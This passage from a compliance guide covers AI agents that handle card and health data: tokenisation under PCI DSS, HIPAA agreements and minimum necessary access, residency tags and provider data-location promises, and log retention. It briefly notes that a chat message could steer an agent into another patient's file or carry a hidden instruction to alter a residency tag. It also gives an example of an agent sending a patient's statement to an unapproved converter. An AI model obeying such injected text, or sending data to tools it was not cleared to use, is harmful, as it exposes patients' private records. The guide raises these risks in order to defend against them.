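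A single-use card number works for one purchase but looks like any other card number. The definition of cardholder data makes no exception for it, so a company should ask its bank before treating systems that hold one as outside the scope of payment-card rules. The clearer benefit is that a thief gains little from a number that has already been used. Companies can also limit a substitute card number to one merchant, a maximum amount or a short lifetime. Some financial technology firms now issue agents cards that cover anything from a single transaction to a recurring budget, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026).

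A truncated card number has permanently lost some of its digits. It cannot be used to pay for anything, but it lets an agent write "the card ending in 4821". Masking only hides digits on a screen while the full number stays in the system behind it, so it takes nothing out of scope. If a hash of the same card number is also available, an attacker can reconstruct the original from the hash and the truncated number with little effort, so companies that keep both need extra controls.

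Encryption helps less than one might expect. Encrypted card numbers generally remain in scope, especially where the decryption key is within reach.

### The refund, with and without the number

In the first run, the application passes the patient's message, including the card number, to the model unchanged. The payment service doesn't need the number for the refund, but the model may copy it into a comment on the refund request or into the confirmation email.

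In the second run, the company places a small filter between the chat box and the agent. The filter recognises the card number, sends it to the payment service and receives a token. It replaces the number in the message with the token and the last four digits. The model outputs a refund request containing the token, the charge number and the amount, and the payment service matches the token to the card.

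| Component | Card number in the prompt | Token in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Chat box and filter | In scope | In scope, because the number still arrives here |
| Agent's application | In scope; sends the number out six times | Holds no number; in scope only if it could affect the number's security |
| Model provider | In scope as a service provider | Receives no number |
| Logs and memory | In scope wherever they hold the number | Hold a token and four digits |
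| Payment service | In scope; may receive the number again in a comment | In scope; holds the number and matches the token |

In the second row, whether the application is in scope depends largely on the agent's payment key. If the key can retrieve full card numbers, an attacker who controlled the agent could retrieve them too, and the application stays in scope. If the key only permits refunds, and the application is properly segmented from the systems that hold card numbers, the company can make a good case that the application is out of scope. An assessor would still have to verify the segmentation. The filter can also fail, for example on a photograph of the card, and the card number then reaches the agent as it did in the first run.

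A refund normally goes back to the card that paid, so here the filter could just delete the number. A token would be needed if the patient wanted to pay a bill with a new card.

### EMVCo's draft framework

A token hides the card number but does not show what the cardholder agreed to. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a shopper who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. The first three purchases stay within the limit. The fourth exceeds it, but the payment credential is still valid and the shop has done nothing wrong.

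EMVCo (2026), the technical body that manages the EMV specifications for card payments, published a draft framework for such cases on 1 September. It proposes "Intent Services", a shared layer in which the parties to a payment can register, look up and update what a consumer has authorised before, during and after a transaction. The draft concentrates on continuing authority, such as permission for recurring purchases or a running budget. Later work may add ways to identify the agent and to mark a payment as made by an agent. The comment period closed on 30 September, and adoption is voluntary. *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a survey in which 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments.

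The draft concerns agents that pay on a consumer's behalf, so it would not govern the telehealth company's refunds. It would matter if the patient used her own agent to pay her medical bills up to a monthly limit. Her instructions would become a record that the card issuer, the merchant and others could consult, and a record of regular payments to a dermatology service reveals something about her health. The draft limits retrieval to authorised parties, but the record would still create a new flow of personal data, even if it contained no card number.

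The design of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) prevents shopping agents from accessing card data and leaves that data to specialised payment companies. The second run of the refund divided the work in the same way, but with the merchant's agent instead of the customer's.

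## Health data under HIPAA: contracts, minimum access and audit trails

The telehealth company's agent can refund a double charge without seeing the card number, but it needs part of the patient's record to check whether she had one appointment or two. HIPAA governs which outside companies may receive the record, how much of it the agent may use, and how the company protects the record and logs access to it.

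### When HIPAA applies to an agent

HIPAA's Privacy Rule, which governs how organisations use and disclose protected health information (PHI), applies only to covered entities and their business associates, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The HIPAA Privacy Rule*. HIPAA can therefore apply to a model's use in one conversation but not in the next, depending on who the agent works for.

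When the billing agent reads the Seville patient's record, it acts for the telehealth company, and the model provider is a business associate. If she then downloads her record and uploads it to a consumer assistant to ask what a diagnosis code means, HIPAA does not protect the uploaded copy, because no covered entity hired that assistant's provider. The company's own copy is still PHI. Other American laws may apply to the upload, such as the Federal Trade Commission's rule on breaches of health apps.

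If a nurse at the company pastes the same record into a personal account with the same assistant, the company has disclosed PHI to a firm that never agreed to protect it. The law firm Holland & Hart warns in *AI Chatbots and HIPAA* (2026) that staff can make this mistake without noticing, since the approved and consumer versions of a chatbot may look identical.

A new Privacy Rule, which HHS announced on 16 November, will probably make the patient's upload more common because it recognises personal health apps as a way for people to receive their electronic records. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, describes these as consumer apps that no covered entity or business associate manages. A covered entity must send records to such an app if it can produce them in the right form. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health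 apps* (2026) adds that one technology company may offer both a patient's app and a product that works for hospitals. The telehealth company therefore can't rely on an AI company's name alone to decide how to treat a request, and has to establish whether the patient or an organisation is asking.

### The chain of agreements

A covered entity must have a business associate agreement in place before a contractor receives PHI. In the agreement, the contractor promises to follow the Security Rule, HIPAA's requirements for protecting electronic PHI, and to report security incidents, including breaches. It also promises to obtain the same commitments from its subcontractors. According to HHS's *Summary of the HIPAA Security Rule*, the contractor, not the covered entity, needs an agreement with each subcontractor that handles PHI.

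If the telehealth company bought its billing agent from a vendor, the chain could run like this:

1. The company signs an agreement with the agent vendor.
2. The vendor signs one with the model provider and one with each outside tool that receives PHI, such as a hosted memory store.
3. The model provider signs one with any subcontractor that handles PHI for it, such as a cloud host.

The company would then have no contract with the model provider, even though the provider receives the record five times. HIPAA allows this, but a company that wants to trace its data would benefit from asking the vendor for a list of everyone else who receives it.

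In the example, the company built the agent itself, so it signs agreements directly with the model provider, the email host and, if it uses one, a memory vendor. The record lookup needs no agreement as long as the company runs the database itself. HIPAA exempts financial institutions that only process payments, so the payment service probably needs no agreement for the refund, but it would need one if it also managed patients' accounts for the company. As under the GDPR, the web search needs an agreement only if the model puts the patient's details in the search phrase.

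An agreement with a provider must cover the product the company uses. Holland & Hart explain that the large AI companies typically offer agreements for only some of their enterprise tools and none of their consumer tools. The company should check that its agreement covers its product tier and each feature it switches on, including web search and stored conversations.

An agreement also can't authorise a use that would be illegal for the covered entity itself. *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) suggests adding limits on the use of PHI to train or improve models, and a right for the covered entity to audit the vendor.

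The free document converter that the agent found in a public directory is easier to judge under HIPAA than under the GDPR, because the company doesn't have to decide whether the converter's operator was a processor or a controller. The patient's bank statement became PHI when she sent it to the company to dispute a medical bill, and the operator has not signed a business associate agreement. The disclosure therefore breaks the rule, and HIPAA presumes a breach unless a risk assessment shows a low probability that the data was compromised. If there was a breach, the company must notify the patient without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering it. These rules apply even though nobody intended the call, so an allowlist of tools for PHI has to match the list of signed agreements.

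### Minimum necessary

The minimum necessary standard requires a covered entity to make reasonable efforts to limit the PHI it uses, discloses or requests to the minimum needed for the purpose. It covers payment and health care operations, meaning the administrative work of running a clinic. Settling a billing complaint counts as payment, so the standard applies to the billing agent whether or not the model provider has signed a business associate agreement.

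Holland & Hart think that pasting a whole patient record into a chatbot to draft one letter probably breaks HIPAA's minimum necessary standard. An agent can do the equivalent with a single tool call. Suppose a patient-record lookup returns 40 fields, the agent needs only two of them, and five requests to the model carry the result. The model provider then receives 200 field values instead of 10. Telling the model to ignore the other 38 fields would not help, because the provider would already have them. The company has to change the lookup or filter its result before the first request goes out.

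A narrow lookup can return too little to resolve a case. If the patient's double charge involves two appointments on one day, the agent may need a third field, and if the tool can't return it, a staff member will have to handle the case. The company could offer a second lookup for these cases and log the reason for each use. That takes more work than building one general tool, but the standard requires reasonable efforts, and a billing office can predict most of the fields it needs.

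The minimum necessary standard does not apply to disclosures for treatment, because a doctor who receives an incomplete record may miss an allergy. Treatment includes coordinating and managing care as well as providing it, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *HIPAA Privacy Rule in Focus* (2025), which reports guidance from HHS's Office for Civil Rights.

If the telehealth company had a second agent that prepared case summaries for its dermatologists, relying on this exception to send the model provider whole records would be risky. The regulation's wording covers disclosures to a health care provider, and requests by one, for treatment. A company that runs a language model is not a health care provider, even when a doctor reads the output. Holland & Hart state the exception more broadly, as covering disclosures for treatment, but warn that a treatment purpose does not remove the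 need for an agreement with the vendor.

The exception also gives people a reason to label a request as treatment when it isn't. In March 2026 a federal court in California permanently barred GuardDog Telehealth from requesting records through two national exchange frameworks. Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* reports that the company had allegedly obtained thousands of patients' records by falsely claiming a treatment purpose. An agent could make the same false claim without anyone intending it if the model fills in the purpose field and "treatment" returns the most data. The application should set that field instead, based on the agent's task.

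**Records with extra protection.** HIPAA mostly protects all PHI alike. The Congressional Research Service notes that the main exception is psychotherapy notes, which organisations keep apart from the rest of the record. A clinic generally needs the patient's specific written authorisation to disclose these notes, and Holland & Hart considers it probably unlawful to enter them into an AI tool without that authorisation, even under a signed agreement. Separate federal rules protect addiction treatment records. The safest design gives the billing agent no access to either kind of record.

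### Risk analysis, access controls and audit controls

The Security Rule requires an organisation to make an accurate and thorough assessment of the risks to all the electronic PHI it holds, then reduce those risks to a reasonable level. It doesn't prescribe particular products, and the organisation chooses its measures by considering its size, its technical systems, the cost, and how likely and serious each risk is. According to Morgan Lewis, Paula Stannard, who directs the Office for Civil Rights, told a conference in April that the rule applies to AI as it does to any other technology. The risks she listed included data leakage and the exposure of PHI where no agreement is in place.

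The analysis for the billing agent has to include the copies that the run leaves with the model provider and in the memory, the email and the logs. An organisation must also reassess its safeguards when its systems change, so it should revisit the analysis when it connects a new tool to the agent. Stannard's office already penalises organisations that fail to complete a thorough analysis, and it plans to extend enforcement to those without a detailed plan for managing the risks they found.

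**Access controls.** The rule allows access to PHI only where it suits the user's role, and the regulation expressly includes software programs among the users an organisation grants access to. The billing agent therefore needs its own role, narrower than that of a billing clerk who also handles insurance appeals.

The company must also verify the identity of anyone seeking access to PHI, which is harder in a chat box. Someone could give the agent the Seville patient's name and ask what her appointment was for. If the model chooses which patient number goes into the lookup, a persuasive message might open her file. The company can prevent this by requiring patients to log in and having the application take the patient number from the login, so that no text in the chat can change it.

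**Audit controls.** An organisation must record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic PHI. The rule also requires a unique identifier for each user, so the separate agent credentials that the payment-card principles recommend are useful here too. When an employee directs the agent, the log entry needs to identify both.

An identifier alone would not reveal a wrong access. A privacy officer who reviews staff access can look for an employee who opened a neighbour's file. The billing agent may open any patient's file, so the officer needs something to compare each access with. The trace that the company keeps for the GDPR already records each tool call and the decision to allow or block it. For the Seville complaint, the entry should also contain:

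- the agent's identifier, and the login or employee on whose behalf it acted
- the time, the patient's number and the names of the fields the lookup returned
- the complaint number that gave the agent a reason to look

Software can use these entries to flag every lookup that has no matching complaint. The rule does not specify such a list, and an organisation could comply with less. It does require organisations to keep certain compliance documents for six years, but that is separate from how long to keep the agent's own copies.

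### The new Privacy Rule and the delayed Security Rule

The government first proposed the Privacy Rule changes in January 2021 and expected to issue them in August 2026, but published them three months late. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the congressional auditor, gives 19 November as the publication date and 19 January 2027 as the effective date. Covered entities then have 180 days to comply, until mid-July 2027. Pennic reports a longer transition for amending certain business associate agreements.

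The new rule cuts the time for answering a patient's request for her records from 30 days to 15, with one possible extension. The right of access covers medical notes, billing records and anything else an organisation uses to make decisions about a person. If the billing agent uses its memory note to decide how to handle the Seville patient's next complaint, she can probably request the note too, and the company would have to find it and produce it within the 15 days.

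The final rule's effect on the minimum necessary standard is less certain. The 2021 proposal included an exception that would let organisations share more of a record for care coordination and case management. In July 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) still listed an exception of this kind, for disclosures involving health plans, only as something the final rule might contain. GAO reports that HHS's aims for the final rule include sharing PHI for care coordination, which is consistent with the exception but does not confirm it. A company should therefore check the published rule before it gives a care-coordination agent wider access. The exception would not affect the billing agent, because a refund is payment, not care coordination.

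In January 2025, HHS proposed what Emmert (2026), in *HIPAA Update*, calls the first major update to the Security Rule in over twenty years. The proposal would require organisations to keep a written inventory of their technology, including AI software that handles electronic PHI, and a map of how that data moves through their systems. It would also largely end the distinction between "required" and "addressable" measures. At present, an organisation may replace an addressable measure with a reasonable alternative if it documents why the original doesn't suit it.

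HHS argued that the old rule no longer matched the threat. Reports of large breaches had roughly doubled between 2018 and 2023, mainly because of hacking and ransomware, and its investigators kept finding organisations that had neglected basic steps. Hospital and provider groups asked HHS in 2025 to withdraw the proposal, objecting to its cost and short compliance deadline. HHS itself estimated the cost at about $9 billion in the first year and about $6 billion in each of the next four.

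Health care has a bad record of breaches, and a small hospital could struggle to pay for every measure at once. But the total covers the whole industry and includes many safeguards unrelated to agents, so it is a poor guide to the cost of listing AI tools. The agent's part of the telehealth company's inventory would have seven entries, one for each component and one for the application that connects them. The company needs most of that information for its risk analysis anyway.

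The government has moved its target for the final version from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Alston & Bird's *HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027* (2026). The law firm still expects HHS to finish the rule in some form, despite strong industry opposition. The final rule may be milder, since Stannard has said her office will weigh the proposal against the Trump administration's call for "common sense regulation".

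### One lookup, two patients

HIPAA protects a record from Seville and one from Ohio alike, and the GDPR adds duties for the patient in Seville.

| Situation | Patient in Ohio | Patient in Seville |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the record to settle a bill | HIPAA allows this without her authorisation | The company also needs a legal basis and a condition for using health data under the GDPR |
| The lookup returns the whole file | Breaks the minimum necessary standard | Breaks that standard and the GDPR's limit on unnecessary data |
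| The model provider receives the record | Business associate agreement | The same agreement, plus a GDPR processor contract |
| The memory note is wrong or unwanted | She can ask the company to amend it if it is part of her record | She can also ask for correction or deletion under the GDPR |
| The record reaches a tool without an agreement | Notice to her within 60 days, if it is a breach | The same notice, and normally a report to a data protection authority within 72 hours |
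| She uploads her record to a consumer assistant | HIPAA does not apply | HIPAA does not apply, but the GDPR binds a provider that serves people in Spain |

Protection also varies within the United States. Many states have stricter rules than HIPAA for some kinds of data, such as HIV status, mental health or reproductive health, and a clinic must follow whichever law protects the patient more. The company therefore needs to know each patient's state as well as country.

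For billing, the company can use one narrow lookup for everyone, since both laws limit the agent to what the complaint requires. The agent that prepares case summaries is harder to design. If HIPAA's treatment exception applies, the company could send the model provider an Ohio patient's whole record without breaching the minimum necessary standard. The GDPR has no such exception, so the company would have to show that each part of the Seville patient's record is necessary for the summary. It could reasonably include her allergies and past skin conditions, but it would have trouble justifying her billing history in a dermatologist's summary.

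## Residency tags: recording and enforcing where data may go

The records of the patients in Seville and Ohio also differ in where the telehealth company may send them. The company can record those limits as residency tags, labels that state the regions where an organisation may store or process data. If every record and every tool has a tag, software can compare the two before each tool call. The comparison is easy, but filling in the tags correctly is harder, partly because vendors use "residency" for several different promises.

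### Storage, processing and staff access

A provider may store conversations, files and memory notes in one country and run the model that reads them in another, because it can send each request to whichever data centre has spare capacity. Staff in a third country may be able to open the stored copy, for instance to investigate misuse. A promise about one of these locations does not cover the others. OpenAI began offering storage in Europe in February 2025, but organisations that use ChatGPT could not choose to run the model there until January 2026, according to updates to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025).

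Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, covers all three locations. The customer chooses a geography for storage. A separate setting determines whether the model runs within that geography, anywhere in a wider zone such as the EU, or anywhere Microsoft offers it. Microsoft's reviewers may read prompts that its systems flag as possible abuse, and for models deployed in Europe, those reviewers work in Europe. This applies only to models that Microsoft hosts.

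The EU Data Boundary is Microsoft's commitment to store and process its business customers' data within the EU and four neighbouring countries. Microsoft acknowledges that when its employees open that data from outside the boundary, European law treats this as a transfer, even though the data stays in the same data centre.

### Transfers, local storage and barred recipients

The GDPR allows companies to transfer personal data outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, only under certain conditions. One condition is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough. Switzerland has one. The Commission's 2023 decision on the United States covers only American companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Without an adequacy decision, the sender usually relies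 on standard contractual clauses, ready-made terms that bind the recipient to European standards, and must assess whether local law would undermine them. The EU's Court of Justice has struck down two earlier arrangements for the United States, so a company should record which condition supports each transfer so that it can find the affected tools if that condition no longer holds.

The telehealth company makes a transfer when it passes the record of a patient in Spain to a model provider in the United States, because the GDPR applies to the company. The EDPB does not count a patient sending her own data directly to an American company as a transfer.

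An agent can make data transfers that nobody planned. In an example from Navaie's IAPP article, an assistant asked only to book an appointment sends part of a doctor's message to a translation service outside the EEA because the message contains an Italian phrase. The organisation then needs a legal basis for the transfer and a risk assessment. The AEPD expects the controller's records to name the destination country. A controller with no suitable safeguard should consider redesigning the agent or choosing a different type.

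Other laws do require local storage. Germany's Fiscal Code generally requires businesses to keep their tax books and records in Germany, or elsewhere in the EU if they are electronic, unless the tax office approves another location. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU-Region für Claude*, calls this rule a stronger reason than the GDPR for asking whether an AI provider keeps data in Europe. The rule would affect the telehealth company if it opened a German branch and let the agent store the branch's invoices.

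The US Department of Justice's rule on bulk sensitive data prohibits or restricts deals that would give countries of concern, or people and companies under their control, access to large amounts of Americans' health, financial, genetic or location data. The department's *Data Security* describes the rule as "effectively export controls". CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule* lists the countries as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. Every part of the rule has been in force since October 2025 (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026, *Act before the notice arrives*).

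For health data, "bulk" means records on more than 10,000 Americans within twelve months, counted across all dealings with the same recipient. An agent that sends a tool one patient's data per call could therefore pass the threshold without sending a large file. A service that runs in Ireland can belong to a Chinese company, so the agent's operator needs to record who owns each tool as well as where it runs.

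### How a tag follows the data

A tagging scheme has four steps.

1. **Tag data at the source.** When the application reads a record, it attaches the set of regions where that record may go, along with the reason. It takes both from the database, not from the model.
2. **Tag each tool.** Staff list every region the tool uses for processing, storage, backups and staff access, including those of its subcontractors. If the vendor cannot name the regions, the tag is "anywhere".
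3. **Carry tags into new text.** When the model writes a summary, an email or a search phrase, the application works out a tag for it from the tags of everything the model had read.
4. **Check each call.** Before it runs a tool, the application compares the tool's regions with those allowed for the text, then allows or blocks the call and logs the decision.

The application should keep residency tags in its own records, outside the prompt. A model can leave out a tag when it rewrites text, and a patient's message could contain a hidden instruction to change one.

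Text built from several sources may go only to regions allowed for all of them. If *A* stands for a set of allowed regions, then for text built from *n* sources:

*A*(text) = *A*(source 1) ∩ *A*(source 2) ∩ … ∩ *A*(source *n*)

The symbol ∩ keeps only the regions that appear in every set. If *R* stands for the regions a tool uses, the call passes only if

*R*(tool) ⊆ *A*(text)

which means that every region the tool uses is in the allowed set. The software gate described earlier can add this check on the data in each call.

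### Two records and an email tool

Suppose the telehealth company decides to keep its Spanish patients' records in the EEA. This is stricter than the GDPR requires, but it spares the company from justifying a transfer for each tool. HIPAA does not require PHI to stay in a particular country, so the company can allow its American patients' records in both the United States and the EEA. Its email tool runs in the United States.

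On Friday the billing manager asks the agent for a report on the week's double charges. If the report covers only the patient in Ohio, the allowed set is {US, EEA}. The email tool's only region, the US, is in that set, so the application allows the email. If the report also covers the patient in Seville, the allowed set is {EEA} ∩ {US, EEA} = {EEA}, and the application blocks the email.

| Text built from | Allowed regions | Email tool in the US | Email tool in the EEA | Email tool that may use either |
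|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Ohio record | US, EEA | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The Seville record | EEA | Block | Pass | Block |
| Both records | EEA | Block | Pass | Block |

The last column shows why the rule requires every region a tool can use to be allowed. A tool that can use either region might send the Seville record to the United States when it is busy.

The company could switch to an email host in the EEA, or it could sign standard contractual clauses with its present host and add an exception to the Spanish tag. The exception should name the host, because the clauses cover only that host and another American tool might have no such contract.

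The language model also needs a residency tag, because its provider receives everything the agent reads. If the model runs only in the United States, the application has to stop as soon as the lookup returns the Seville record, before it sends the model another request. Checking only the email would be too late, because the provider would already have the record. These checks don't cover the company's own billing staff in the United States, who can still open the record unless the company restricts their access separately.

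### How the allowed set shrinks

An application cannot tell which part of a conversation led the model to write a particular argument, so it is safest to assume that every argument depends on everything the model has read. Once the billing agent has looked up the Seville record, even a search for a bank's refund times may go only to the EEA, although the query contains nothing about the patient. The application would block a search tool that might run outside the EEA.

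Reading more data can only shrink the allowed set or leave it unchanged. Suppose the agent then reads a record from an American health programme whose contract requires the data to stay in the United States. The allowed set becomes {EEA} ∩ {US}, which is empty. Neither the tools nor the model may receive the conversation, so the run has to end. An empty set is more likely if the agent keeps all its notes in a single memory.

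Without any exceptions, a strict scheme would block many harmless calls, and staff would be tempted to widen the tags until the blocking stopped. Companies can reduce the problem by having the agent search before it opens a record, or by giving each patient a separate conversation. They can also let the application choose a search phrase from an approved list, so that nothing the model writes leaves the company. Staff could approve other exceptions one at a time, but each approval relies on somebody's judgement that the text reveals nothing.

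### Summaries, notes and lost tags

A tag is attached to a stored piece of text but is not part of its words. If the agent's memory stores only the words of its note about the Seville patient, the note will have no tag when the agent retrieves it next month. A gate that treats untagged text as unrestricted would then let the agent send the note to any tool.

The memory store has to save each note with its tag, and the gate should treat untagged text as the most restricted kind. This will block some harmless text, especially in the first weeks, when most older files have no tags. The gate will not help when an employee copies a sentence from the agent's report into a new email, because that email never passes through it. Software that scans outgoing text for sensitive data can catch some of these cases.

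### Caches, fallback routes and subcontractors

A tool's tag can also be wrong because its vendor uses places that the product's stated region doesn't mention.

Copies are one cause. OpenAI stores data in some regions where it does not run models. For those regions, it warns that longer prompt caching, which keeps parts of a request ready for reuse, may involve processing and temporarily storing content elsewhere. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* states that backups and replicas of customer content stay in the chosen region, but it limits the promise about running the model there to work done on graphics processors. If a clerk uploaded the Seville patient's bank statement to a ChatGPT workspace set to Europe, OpenAI might still extract the text from the file somewhere else.

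Fallback routing can send a request to another region when its usual one is busy. Under Microsoft's flex routing setting, Copilot, including agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, may run models in the United States, Canada or Australia during peak demand. The setting is on by default for eligible European customers who joined after 25 March 2026, though an administrator can switch it off. At Google, an EU administrator who turns on Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of its newer models, has to accept a warning that requests will go to the global region, according to Google Cloud's *Data residency for Gemini Enterprise Standard and Plus Editions*.

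The location of an endpoint, the web address to which an application sends its requests, can also be misleading about where data is processed. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports comments by practitioners on LinkedIn and Reddit about an endpoint in Sweden for Anthropic's Claude models, whose deployment type allowed the model to run anywhere. One practitioner worked with a large Dutch bank that refused to use the models there for that reason. The comments don't show how many customers misread the address, but InfoQ confirmed from Microsoft's documentation that Claude had no European data zone at the time.

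Subcontractors can change a tool's regions without any action by the customer. Microsoft offers Claude in Copilot, with Anthropic as its subcontractor. In January 2026, Microsoft listed these models as exceptions to its EU Data Boundary and left them off by default for European customers. In November, it promised to bring their processing inside the boundary by the end of the year (Lamanna, *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*, 2026). From 9 December, it will switch them on for European customers whose administrators have not disabled them, according to Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026). Claude models that require Anthropic to retain data, such as Fable 5, remain off by default, and Anthropic stores that data outside the terms of Microsoft's customer agreement.

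A tool's tag should therefore include the date of the last check and the settings it assumes. Microsoft publishes its changes to the boundary as a feed, so a company can at least learn of them promptly.

### What four providers promise

The main providers differ more in where they run the model than in where they store data. The table compares their official documents for organisations that build their own agents.

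| Provider | Storage | Where the model runs | Agent features outside the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ten regions, including the US and Europe | In the chosen region for the US, Europe and the United Arab Emirates; possibly elsewhere for the other seven | The Agents endpoint is not among the eligible services; outside MCP servers follow their own policies |
| Anthropic | US only | US, or anywhere | No European storage for agents' memory |
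| Google Cloud | The chosen location | In one country, in the US or EU, or anywhere, depending on the endpoint | The commitment on AI data location omits Agent Runtime, Memory Bank, Sessions, Code Execution, RAG Engine and Google Search |
| Microsoft | The chosen geography | In that geography, in a US or EU zone, or anywhere | Features in preview may not meet the storage terms |

Anthropic's entry describes its own service, but customers can also reach Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds, where the endpoint or a similar setting determines the region. On Anthropic's own service, a company can restrict an agent to the United States and run its tools on its own machines, but Anthropic still stores the agent's memory. Anthropic charges 10% extra to run its newer models only in the United States, and OpenAI charges 10% extra for regional endpoints on models released since March 2026.

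According to Google's product documentation, Memory Bank, Sessions and Agent Runtime can keep stored data in the US or the EU, but code execution cannot keep it in the EU. However, Google Cloud's contractual list of services covered by its AI data location commitment includes none of the four. A company that relies on regional storage for these features should ask Google which contract term guarantees it.

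Across the four, the promises are firmest for a single request to a model and weaker for memory, web search and outside tools, the parts that make the software an agent. For the Seville record, the telehealth company could use a model that runs in Europe, keep the memory in its own European database and supply its own search tool. It would still have to check which countries each region includes. OpenAI's "Europe" includes Switzerland, which is outside the EEA, so a strict {EEA} tag would block that region. Because Switzerland has an adequacy decision, the company could safely add it to the tag.

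All of these documents describe only what providers promise, and customers cannot see which data centre handled a request. Anthropic's interface comes closest to a check at each call. It rejects requests for regions the customer has not allowed, and its response includes the region where the model ran. The customer can log that region and raise an alarm if it does not match the tag, but by then the data has already been sent. The logged region is also Anthropic's own report, so the customer would need an independent audit to confirm it.

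## Retention: how long each copy of the data is kept

A residency tag limits where a copy of the Seville patient's data may go, but it doesn't set a date for deleting it. The telehealth company therefore needs a retention limit for each copy, which is the longest time it may keep that copy. A single limit for the whole agent would not work because some rules require the company to delete data, others require it to keep records for months or years, and outside companies hold several of the copies.

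### Where one refund leaves copies

After the refund, the patient's data may remain in six kinds of place.

- **The session.** The company can delete the conversation that its own application stores. If a provider hosts the agent, the company has to delete the session through the provider's interface.
- **Long-term memory.** The company can delete the note about the double charge from its own database. If a vendor hosts the memory, the vendor has to offer a way to delete single notes.
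- **The search index.** Suppose the agent can search old complaints for similar cases. Indexing software cuts each complaint into passages and stores an embedding of each one, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Whoever runs the index controls deletion, and deleting the original complaint may leave the passages in place.
- **Traces.** The company controls the traces on its own systems. If it exports them to a monitoring service, that service's retention rules apply, as Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains.
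- **The model provider's logs.** The provider deletes these on its own timetable, and the company can only choose among the settings and contracts on offer.
- **The logs of outside tools.** The email host is a processor, so it must delete mail when the company instructs it to. The payment service keeps some transaction records for its own legal duties, and the company can't order it to delete those. Data that the agent sends to an outside MCP server falls under that server's own policy, according to OpenAI.

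The AEPD points out that an outside service may run its own agents, whose memories can store the data too. Each system may also have backups that are kept longer than the original.

### Duties to delete and duties to keep

| Rules | What to delete | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Personal data that the purpose no longer requires, and data covered by a valid erasure request | Evidence of compliance, for no fixed period |
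| PCI DSS | Card security codes once the bank has authorised the payment, even if encrypted; card numbers with no remaining legal or business need | Audit logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months ready for immediate analysis |
| HIPAA | No fixed deadline | Required documentation for six years after its creation, or after it was last in effect if that is later |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No fixed deadline | Automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |

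Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, a company may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose of the processing requires. The company chooses the period and has to justify it.

PCI DSS bans keeping a card's security code, the short number that online shops ask for. If the patient had typed hers into the chat, a log of the full message would break that ban. If the log came from a system in scope, the company would also have to keep it for a year, so it would need to remove the code and leave the rest. The filter that replaces card numbers could also remove the code before the message is logged.

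**HIPAA.** The six-year period applies to policies, risk analyses and written records of the actions that the rules require an organisation to document. HIPAA sets no period for raw access logs, and state law usually determines how long a clinic keeps patient records. One reason to keep access logs for six years anyway is that HHS can seek penalties that long after a violation, and the logs may be the company's best defence. But the logs would show who had seen a dermatologist, and keeping them that long would be hard to justify for the company's Spanish patients. The company could instead keep the written report of each log review for six years and delete the raw entries sooner.

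**EU AI Act.** Article 26, as published on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to keep the logs under their control. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, places the same duty on the system's provider. Neither duty applies yet. The EU has postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or credit assessment, to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The rules for AI built into products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*. The billing agent is probably not high-risk, since it only settles charges, but an agent that ranked the company's job applicants would be. The Act treats logs as records of events, so the company could probably meet the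 minimum without keeping the full text of every application.

When these duties conflict, the company can't just follow the longest period. The GDPR lets a company refuse to erase data that it must process under a legal obligation, but only if that obligation comes from EU or member state law. The company therefore can't use this exception to refuse the Seville patient's erasure request because of HIPAA or its card contract. It can rely on another exception, for legal claims, and on the GDPR's own duties to secure data and demonstrate compliance. Those grounds support keeping a short record of who opened her file much better than they support keeping the whole conversation.

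### Separating content from events

The company can satisfy both sides by splitting its logs. Content means the words and values that passed through the agent, such as the patient's message or the record that the lookup returned. An event record states only what happened. For the lookup, it could read:

*14:03, billing agent, patient code K7Q2, patient-record lookup, fields: appointment date and number of charges, complaint 5512, allowed.*

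This entry is enough to investigate an improper access, and it contains no medical detail. The company can delete the content after a few weeks, once developers no longer need it for debugging, and keep the event record for a year.

The patient code is a pseudonym that the application assigns at random. The application stores the link between code and patient in a separate key table, which few people can open, and an investigator who finds a suspicious entry asks for the link. The company shouldn't compute the code from the patient number, because anyone with a list of patient numbers could repeat the calculation and match every code to a person.

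Pseudonymised logs are still personal data under the GDPR as long as the company can reconnect them to a person. Deleting the patient's row in the key table removes one way to identify her, but the entry above also refers to complaint 5512, which contains her name. The company also has to delete or anonymise the complaint before it can treat the entry as anonymous. A tool's name can give information away too. If the tool were called "dermatology lookup", every entry would disclose something about the patient's health.

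### The Spanish guide's controls on memory

The AEPD recommends four measures that bear directly on retention.

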